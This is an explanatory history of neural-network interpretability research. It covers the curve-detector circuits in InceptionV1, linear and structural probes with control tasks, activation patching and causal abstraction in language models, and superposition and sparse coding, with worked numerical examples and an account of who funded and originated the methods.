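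Across three layers, InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads has separate detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other. Later neurons take positive input from both kinds of detector, so they respond whichever way the dog faces. This surprised Olah's team, because the network could have done something much cruder, such as checking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. *Zoom In* describes only the weights and promises an editing experiment. Olah gave causal evidence for the circuit in a talk that year, reporting that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

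### Ten curve detectors

The team studied one family of neurons far more closely than any other: ten curve detectors in an early layer called 3b. They expected this to take a week, and it took months. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

1. Images optimised to excite them contain curves.
2. The photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected angle.
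3. They respond to drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. As a photograph rotates, one detector's response fades and the next one's rises.
5. The weights leading into them amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that use them detect curved things, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights written by hand on the same principle give similar responses.

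These tests are not fully independent because the last three all rely on the same reading of the weights. Still, a mistake would have to go undetected in both the experiments on responses and the analysis of the weights.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reported the experiments on the neurons' responses. For one of the ten neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had excited it. His labels separated cleanly by activation, with the strong responses going to curves at the neuron's preferred angle and the strongest inhibition to curves turned more than 45 degrees away from it.

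The neuron's weak responses were harder to explain. It fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata had noticed. To measure how much these responses mattered, the team multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 for 1 per cent of images and 1 for another 10 per cent, each group adds 0.1 to its average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output.

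The team attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualized which earlier detectors had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the doubtful images. This explanation is reasonable but slightly circular, because the evidence for the faint curves came from the network itself.

Some drawn curves excited the neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average, but changes that a person could barely see altered its response by several standard deviations. Another weakness is that the ten neurons leave gaps in the range of angles they cover. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two directions, partly fill these gaps.

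Each detector in 3b gets its input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A simpler curve detector connects to a 3b detector of the same orientation through a five-by-five grid whose strong positive weights lie along a curve. The 3b detector adds up evidence that, at each point along the curve, a short piece of curve runs in the right direction. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. When the orientation changes, the whole pattern of weights rotates with it, so understanding one of the ten detectors is enough to understand most of the others. The network computes the grids in two stages. The team multiplied the stages together and ignored a step that sets negative totals to zero, so the grids are slightly idealised.

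Olah and Cammarata then rebuilt the circuit without any training, using a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers according to the principles they had found. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported that the handmade detectors approximate the natural ones over a range of angles and radii. This is strong evidence that the procedure they described is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else, because the team did not understand the role of many small weights.

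The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and in 2021 Olah called it the largest anyone had reverse engineered. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an interview published that year by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, he compared it with language models of hundreds of billions of parameters, at least two million times as many. He considered scale the main weakness of the approach, but he hoped for shortcuts such as the rotating pattern of weights, which can make circuits in early layers up to 50 times simpler. Progress was slow even in InceptionV1. In 2020 Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, and in late 2021 he still put the share at about 30 per cent.

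### Similar circuits in different networks

The third claim had the least support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several well-known image networks, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier studies had found that neurons in different networks often respond to the same images, but this doesn't prove that the neurons detect the same thing. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. A better test would be to find the same features in several networks and show that similar weights connect them.

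The team planned a third article on curves that would compare different models, but it is not among the nine articles Distill lists in the thread. Even so, Olah was more confident by 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that different networks were "literally learning the same weights", but that later layers differ more, since dog detectors don't help a network trained on buildings. He seems to have been more confident than the published comparisons supported. The second claim could still be true if the third claim were false, but researchers would then have to start again with each new network.

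### What the team borrowed from biology and software

Neuroscience contributed methods. Drawn stimuli and tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against something like the angle of a line, are classic tools for studying vision in animals. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper on the cat's visual cortex. The experiments with drawn curves followed similar ones on curve-detecting neurons in animals. Olah and colleagues also credit the vision scientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons. Before *Zoom In* appeared, Olah presented its ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience.

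The idea of a circuit motif, a pattern that recurs in many networks of genes or nerve cells, came from systems biology. Cammarata learned of it from two acquaintances and brought it to the team. *Zoom In* cites Uri Alon's textbook on the subject.

Olah and colleagues used the history of cell biology mostly to defend their project, and none of their experiments depends on it. Some interpretability researchers worried that others saw their work as too qualitative to be science. Olah and colleagues replied that Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope, including the first picture of a cell, were also qualitative. They cite Hooke's book, but for Schwann's three claims they relied on a common biology textbook summary whose original source they couldn't find.

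The comparison with software is closest to the team's goal, yet *Zoom In* cites no work on reverse engineering programs. It borrows the phrase "cleanroom reimplementation", a programmer's term for rebuilding software without copying its code, to describe the handmade curve detectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace Olah's comparisons between networks and code to a 2015 blog post. In his 2021 text for Open Philanthropy, he compared parameters to assembly instructions, the low-level commands a processor carries out. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), he matched the parts of a compiled program with the parts of a network one by one. The comparison is limited because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code, so there may be nothing equally tidy to recover.

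### The Clarity team and the word "mechanistic"

Olah's group at OpenAI was called the Clarity team. In a 2020 talk, Olah listed its other members as Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert and Michael Petrov. Shan Carter, who co-founded Distill, was an OpenAI author on *Zoom In* but is listed in the talk among friends at other organisations.

According to the contribution notes in *Zoom In*, Olah began trying in 2018 to explain neurons by their weights. Goh extended the work and found the first recurring pattern. Cammarata then worked on larger circuits and the curve detectors, and Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors. Cammarata, Schubert, Petrov and Carter built tools.

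Olah's background is the best documented. 80,000 Hours introduced him as a researcher without a degree who had won a Thiel Fellowship in 2012 and then spent four years at Google Brain. The fellowship gives $100,000 to young people who go straight into research or business instead of university. *Zoom In* lists only an OpenAI affiliation for the other authors, but Carter and Schubert had written Distill articles with Olah while he was at Google, and Goh had published one on momentum, a technique for training networks.

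In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, Olah said he had wanted the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set this work apart from saliency maps. He recalled a walk shortly before he left Google Brain, when a senior colleague who was put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to give his work a second look.

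This recollection comes from years later, but it fits his 2020 talk, in which he said that interpretability research generally did not aim to reverse engineer networks. The term "mechanistic interpretability" took longer to settle. *Zoom In* uses "mechanistic" only in its contribution notes, in the phrase "mechanistic implementations of neurons", while Olah's 2021 text for Open Philanthropy uses the full term.

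### The end of Distill

The Circuits thread was also an experiment in publishing. Distill invited short, early-stage articles and criticism from outside experts, and anyone could join the discussion in a chat group. The group had more than 300 members in mid-2020, about 20 of them active, and more than 600 by January 2021. Articles were checked less strictly than earlier Distill articles had been. Authors already in the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed.

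In July 2021, Distill announced a one-year break that it might extend indefinitely. In *Distill Hiatus*, the journal (Distill, 2021) blamed burnout among its volunteer editors, who had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single early article. The editors also no longer believed that a journal could win academic credit for interactive articles. They thought that open-minded institutions would take good work seriously wherever it appeared and that conservative ones would not change their minds. Critics had also complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors.

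The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites. They attributed the move away from journals to their workload and the difficulty of being mentors, authors and judges at once. Olah and Cammarata helped draft the announcement. By then Olah had left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, where he and his colleagues continued the work on their own site.

### Credit for the ideas

The unusually detailed acknowledgements in *Zoom In* are good evidence for premise 1. Olah and colleagues say all their work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Mordvintsev's early explorations at Google. They thank neuroscientists for advice on method, and Tom McGrath of DeepMind for pointing out that interpretability resembled a science without a settled paradigm. Daniel Dewey, one of the Open Philanthropy staff thanked in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, appears again, but in a list of forty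 colleagues and friends thanked for general support and comments.

Acknowledgements can't rule out influence on motives or funding. Olah had safety reasons for the work by 2019, and OpenAI had accepted philanthropic funding. But the dates suggest that the ideas themselves developed independently of effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on mechanistic interpretability in October 2021, it used a description that Olah had written, with the Circuits thread as the main example. *Zoom In* had been public for nineteen months by then, so the funder was taking up an existing programme.

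## Probes and causal interventions: academic research on language models

The Circuits thread was mostly about image networks. By the time *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, university researchers had been studying the insides of language networks for about four years, with different tools. Feature visualisation was of little use to them because grammatical properties such as the past tense can't be shown in a picture. Instead, they trained probes on large collections of text in which linguists had marked the nouns, verbs and clauses.

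### Reading grammar from activations

A language network turns each word into an activation vector h, often with hundreds of numbers. A linear probe uses that vector to compute a score for every possible label k:

s(k) = a(k) · h + b(k)

Here a(k) is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b(k) is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products. The probe's prediction is the label with the highest score. Researchers fit a(k) and b(k) on words whose labels they know, without changing the network's own weights, and then test the probe on new sentences.

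Suppose h has only two numbers, the weights are (−1, 2) for "noun" and (1, 0) for "verb", and both constants are zero. If the network produces (3, 1) for "runs", the noun score is −3 + 2 = −1 and the verb score is 3, so the probe predicts "verb". If it produces (0, 2) for "dog", the noun score is 4 and the verb score is 0, so the probe predicts "noun". Many researchers add a layer of neurons between the vector and the scores so the probe can detect more complicated patterns.

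In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used probes of this second kind on vectors that represent whole sentences. The probes were trained to predict a sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. On the largest vectors from a network trained to reproduce the sentence it had read, a probe got the word order right 91 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The researchers also tested a probe on the average of the vectors of the words in each sentence. It still scored 70 per cent, even though the average is the same whatever the order of the words.

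To find out why, Adi and colleagues withheld the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words. It scored only about three points lower, because some English words usually come before others. When they shuffled the words in every sentence, the score for the averages fell to chance. The averages also revealed sentence length surprisingly well, because the numbers in word vectors scatter around zero and cancel out more when more of them are averaged. In both cases the probe was accurate for a reason that had little to do with how a network represents sentences, and the researchers needed a separate experiment to discover this.

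Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, compared the layers of translation networks. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, although adding the second layer improved the translations. They suggested that lower layers mainly represent the structure of words and higher layers their meaning. They also trained a network to copy Arabic text. It reproduced the sentences extremely well, but its activations were worse for predicting parts of speech than those of the translation networks. So good performance on a task does not guarantee that a probe can find grammar in a network's activations.

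### Sentence trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the structure of a whole sentence. Linguists draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the one it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was". "Store" is four links away, even though it stands right next to "was" on the page. The structural probe tries to turn these tree distances into distances between activation vectors:

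d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The left side is the number of links between words i and j. The right side is the squared distance between their vectors after B, a table of weights, has picked out and recombined parts of those vectors. Researchers fit one B for all sentences, using a collection of sentences whose trees people have drawn.

In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, so they are one link from "chase" and two from each other. Suppose a network gives the words these vectors:

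- dogs: (0, 0, 7)
- chase: (1, 0, 2)
- cats: (1, 1, 9)

The squared distance is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 between "dogs" and "cats", 26 between "dogs" and "chase", and 50 between "chase" and "cats", so the two nouns seem to belong together. If B discards the third number, which might record something like the topic, the squared distances become 2, 1 and 1, the same as in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning found such a B for ELMo and BERT, two language models of the time, but not for the simpler word representations they used as baselines. Neither model was trained on syntax trees. In his own account of the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt cautioned that a probe of this type can establish whether a model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned syntax.

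### Probes that learn random labels

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn the task without much help from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with labels that no network could have learned. For each word in the vocabulary, they picked one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for instance. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

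| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored nearly 93 per cent on a meaningless task, so its 97.3 per cent on the real one is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, and it scored 96.3 per cent on word vectors that had passed through an untrained network, less than a point below its score on ELMo. Judged by accuracy, ELMo's first layer seemed to represent parts of speech slightly better than its second, at 97.2 per cent against 96.6. But the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0, which suggests that probes on the first layer were relying more on the identity of each word.

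Other researchers accepted the need for a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a new kind of probe learned the random labels with 74.48 per cent accuracy. This made it the worst probe in the study by the selectivity measure, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

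*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still presents control tasks as the answer to the worry about memorisation. But even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. The network may not use it, just as the two-pixel edge detector's output does not depend on which side is brighter. To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see what happens to the output.

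### Swapping activations between two runs

Some linguists were already intervening on language models' activations in 2018. Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to adjust a model's activations mid-sentence so that they better represented whether the subject was singular or plural, and the model then made fewer mistakes in matching the verb to the subject. In 2020, Elazar and colleagues removed information about a grammatical property from the activations and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Activation patching is simpler because it needs no probe.

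Suppose researchers want to know where a model stores the country while it completes "The capital of France is". They suspect a particular attention head, a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. As a measure, they take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Here are some invented results:

- **Clean run:** the prompt says "France", and the measure is 4.
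- **Corrupted run:** the prompt says "Italy", and the measure is −2.
- **Patched run:** the prompt says "Italy", but the head has its activation from the clean run. The measure is 1.

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6, or 50 per cent.

If patching another head raises the measure only from −2 to −1.9, it restores less than 2 per cent, and the researchers can rule out that head as an important carrier on its own.

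Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting the "Italy" activation into the "France" run. This tests whether the model needs the head. The two tests can give different results. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, replacing one may leave the answer unchanged, even though it would have restored the answer in the first test. The choice of prompts also affects which heads the experiment can find. A head that detects questions about capitals behaves the same way for France and Italy, so this experiment cannot find it.

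### Gender bias in GPT-2

In April 2020, a month after *Zoom In*, two academic papers applied this kind of swap to language models. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes its name from a statistical method for separating the paths by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The aspirin is a mediator in this example, and Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's answer.

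Their main model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in this ratio:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the activation it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They repeated this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, the average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training.

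They tested attention heads on a different set of sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Changing only 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. For neurons, 4 per cent were enough. Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect while others increased it, so a small group could match the total.

The researchers also found that testing neurons one by one can greatly understate their combined effect. The effects of changing each neuron separately added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Attention heads acted much more independently, and the two figures differed by at most 11.3 per cent. The findings held up in other models that predict the next word, but only partly in models like BERT, which fill in blanks, where the results depended on how the researchers scored answers of several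 words.

### Testing a whole algorithm

The other paper of April 2020, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts), studied how BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. "Not" reverses the direction of the inference, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. The paper began by proposing a short algorithm that captures this, which finds the relation between the two nouns and then reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

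At first, BERT almost completely ignored the negation and got only 2.2 per cent of the negated examples right, but it solved the task after further training. Geiger and colleagues then looked for where it stored the relation between the nouns. Linear probes could read the relation with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of the 36 places examined in the network, so probing could not show which of these places BERT used.

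They then used what they called an interchange intervention, which is activation patching in which the result is compared with the algorithm's prediction. If a vector stores the relation for "elms" and "trees", swapping it into an example about "pugs" and "dogs" should reverse the answer in some cases and leave it unchanged in others, and the algorithm predicts which. At the most promising location in BERT, they swapped vectors between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million times. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicted. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be less than one hundred-millionth.

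This is strong evidence that the agreement was not due to chance, but weak evidence that BERT handles the whole task this way, because the largest group contains less than 4 per cent of the examples. The researchers could not check every place or every combination of examples, and they claimed only that BERT "partially embeds" the algorithm.

The next year, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) connected the method to an existing mathematical theory. In that theory, a simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every change to one of the algorithm's variables has a matching change inside the network that produces the same result. The paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores the sum at a location called L₁.

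For the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researchers also run it on (4, 5, 6), copy its activations at L₁, and insert them into the first run. If L₁ holds x + y, the network now adds 4 + 5 to the original 3 and outputs 12. Any other output means the hypothesis is wrong. To establish the abstraction fully, the researchers must show that the prediction holds for all pairs of inputs, and also for the location that stores z.

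Geiger and colleagues tried this on a harder inference task, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT reached 88 per cent accuracy, while an older type of network reached only 46 per cent. They searched a sample of 1,000 sentence pairs for the largest subset on which each network matched the logical algorithm, and these subsets were much larger for BERT than for the older network. They also ran probes with control tasks on the same activations. The probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every place tested, but interchange interventions showed that BERT used it at only a few.

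Later work extended the theory. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applies it to variables that a network spreads over many neurons, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) builds interchange interventions into a more general mathematics of models. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use causal mediation to organise a survey of mechanistic interpretability for language. Researchers have also combined the older probing methods with causal interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a patch will succeed. Patches from some positions in a text succeed more often than others, so the study shuffles the labels within each position as a control. All 50 of its main probes did better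 than the controls.

### Locating facts and tracing a circuit

Many newcomers first learned about activation patching from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, better known as ROME after its editing method. David Bau had led *Network Dissection*, the study that counted interpretable neurons in image networks, and Yonatan Belinkov had worked on both the early probes and the study of gender bias. A typical prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers added random noise to the words "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored its original activations one at a time.

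Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to differently worded questions. But a successful edit turned out to be weak evidence of where a fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layers where restoring activations had the most effect were not the ones where editing worked best.

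*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) brought patching and circuits together. It was written by Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, a group with effective altruist funding, and at Berkeley. They studied how the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", usually with "Mary". They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads account for most of this behavior, and sorted them into seven groups by function. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the last ones copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the answer.

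To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages, so that those heads carried no information about the particular sentence. The circuit's 26 heads alone preserved 87 per cent of the model's average margin between the right name and the wrong one. This is a good result for a circuit of that size, though it covers only one narrow sentence pattern. Knocking out heads was less conclusive, because when the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over some of the copying. Their stricter tests also revealed gaps in the explanation.

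### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

In December 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research linked to LessWrong. Like causal abstraction, causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about which part of a network computes what, and tests it by swapping activations between inputs. The two methods differ in which swaps they make. In the network that adds (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis is again that L₁ holds x + y:

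- Causal abstraction allows L₁ to come from any input. With (4, 5, 6), the prediction is that the answer changes to 12.
- Causal scrubbing takes L₁ only from inputs with the same x + y, such as (0, 3, 8). The prediction is that the answer remains 6.

A network that never used L₁ would also keep answering 6, so the second test needs another step. Causal scrubbing replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. If the real calculation uses those parts, the answers go wrong. Causal scrubbing then measures how much of the model's performance remains after all these replacements, whereas causal abstraction compares the network's answer after each swap with the algorithm's.

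Causal scrubbing also allows nested swaps, in which the activation brought in comes from a run that has replacements of its own. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines such swaps in general terms, as an extension of the interchange interventions of 2020 and 2021, which were two and a half years old when *Causal Scrubbing* appeared. The academic group at Stanford therefore had the central idea first, and the group with effective altruist funding built a different test on the same operation.

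### A method that began on LessWrong

A writer using the pseudonym nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens on LessWrong in August 2020, in a post about GPT-2. At its last layer, a language model compares its activation vector with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary, and predicts the word with the highest score. The logit lens makes the same comparison at earlier layers, giving the word the model would predict if it stopped there.

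Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "city". If the activation in a middle layer is (1, 3), "Paris" scores 1 and "city" scores 3. If the activation in the last layer is (4, 2), "Paris" scores 4 and "city" scores 2. The model appears to move from a general idea to a specific answer. In GPT-2, the predictions from early layers were often nonsense, but later ones came to resemble the final answer well before the last layer.

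Saphra and Wiegreffe class the logit lens as a probe, one of several designed to follow the model's own way of processing. Unlike an ordinary probe, it requires no training, so it cannot memorise labels as Hewitt and Liang's probes did. Like other probes, however, it shows what a reader could extract from a layer, which critics say leaves the causal explanation largely incomplete. Early layers may also store information in a form that does not fit the stored word vectors, which the lens would miss.

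The logit lens is a limited exception to premise 1. This method, which researchers now use widely, reached the field through a forum close to effective altruism, within months of the first papers on activation patching. However, the post that introduced it was not the product of a grant programme.

### BlackboxNLP and its funders

Most of the academic work centered instead on the BlackboxNLP workshop, which first met in Brussels in November 2018 as part of a major conference on language processing. Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen wrote the report on the first meeting, and Saphra and Wiegreffe also name Belinkov as a founder. The workshop quickly became one of the most popular at any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. It gave researchers an audience they had struggled to find, and in 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

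The workshop also featured new methods. Giulianelli and colleagues presented their adjusted activations at the first meeting, and Geiger and colleagues presented interchange interventions at the third, in November 2020. Researchers outside academic natural language processing could easily miss such papers, and people later complained about researchers failing to read one another's work.

The papers' acknowledgements list both public and corporate funders. A US government award for early-career scientists funded Hewitt and Liang's work. Belinkov and colleagues' study was a collaboration between MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute. A Siebel Fellowship and a Harvard initiative on mind, brain and behaviour supported members of the gender bias team, and Facebook and Google gave faculty grants for the 2021 paper on causal abstraction.

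Companies and public bodies also supported lesser-known probing studies. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019) came out of a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, which was supported by gifts from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mitsubishi Electric. Science Foundation Ireland and a European Union regional fund paid for *Probing with Noise* (2022). The European Research Council and two Israeli government bodies paid for *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023).

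None of these acknowledgements mentions an effective altruist funder. ROME, however, acknowledges an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, along with support from the US defence research agency DARPA and the Israel Science Foundation. So by 2022 the movement was funding academics who had developed these methods without its money.

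## Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Polysemantic neurons were a nuisance in image networks, and in language models they seem to be the norm. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model at Anthropic that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The best-known remedy is a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions, only a few of which are used to represent any one activation vector. Neuroscientists, academic language researchers, Anthropic and researchers funded by effective altruist grants all contributed to this remedy, so it is a harder case for premise 1 than saliency maps or probes.

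### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to carry three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. Both units are polysemantic, since the first unit's activation changes with all three features and the second unit's changes with B and C. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products.

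If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. The two −0.5s are interference, which occurs because the directions for B and C overlap with A's. A neuron that sets negative totals to zero removes this interference, leaving the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B appear at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the layer loses all three.

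Whether this is a good bargain depends on how rare the features are. Say that each is present one time in ten, independently of the others, and measure the error by the squared differences between the readings and the truth. The error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so on average it is

(3 × 0.1² × 0.9) × 0.5 + 0.1³ × 3 = 0.0165

The layer could instead store A and B at right angles and always guess 0.1 for C. Its average error would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, more than five times as large as with superposition. But if each feature is present half the time, the average error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.25 when the layer drops C.

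Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the whole calculation as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, and W is the table of their directions. Multiplying by W packs the features into the layer, and multiplying by Wᵀ reads them back. The constants b were zero in the example, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and Harvard, used training to determine the directions. They made artificial data with 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, and trained a network with five units to recover them. When all the features were always present, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. Another network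 computed the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, so superposition can be used for computation as well as storage.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, and Elhage and colleagues published their comments alongside the paper. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in toy models with 1,000 features. Most features were either almost fully represented or not represented at all, and the more frequent ones were represented better. But toy networks are weak evidence about large ones, and Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize".

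### Sparse coding, from the visual cortex to BERT

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, trained a program to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from as few components as possible. The components it learned were short edges at particular angles, much like the patterns that excite cells in the visual cortex. In 1997 they extended the method to dictionaries with more components than a patch has pixels. Elhage and colleagues point out that neuroscientists usually think of neurons as a sparse code for the outside world, whereas interpretability researchers look for a sparse code hidden behind the neurons.

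In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to language, citing the 1997 paper. They converted word vectors, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words, into sparse ones. The sparse vectors were easier to interpret than the originals in a test where human judges had to spot the word that did not belong in a list.

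Sanjeev Arora and colleagues at Princeton applied sparse coding to words with several meanings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They proposed that the vector of such a word is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. The vector for "apple", for example, might be 0.16 "fruit" plus 0.22 "mobile and IT", plus smaller amounts of "dessert" and "organism", and a remainder. Elhage and colleagues call this work the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial networks.

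Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the method from fixed word vectors to BERT's activations, which change with context. They argued that probes can only confirm structures that researchers already have in mind. A dictionary needs no labels, so it might reveal structures they hadn't thought of. They learned one dictionary for all of BERT's 12 layers and examined the words that activated each entry most strongly.

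One entry responded to the word "left" in any sense at the bottom of the network, but by the fourth layer it responded only to "left" as in "departed". The strength of its response alone identified the verb about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (96.5 against 96.3 on a standard measure of accuracy). Another entry responded to conversions between units, such as inches to centimetres, a pattern linguists had not thought to look for.

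Olshausen wrote the paper with three others, 25 years after his work on vision. He belonged to Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, which is unrelated to Redwood Research. The neuroscientists and the Circuits team cited the same literature, and they were also in contact, since Olah had presented the ideas of *Zoom In* at the center.

### The sparse autoencoder

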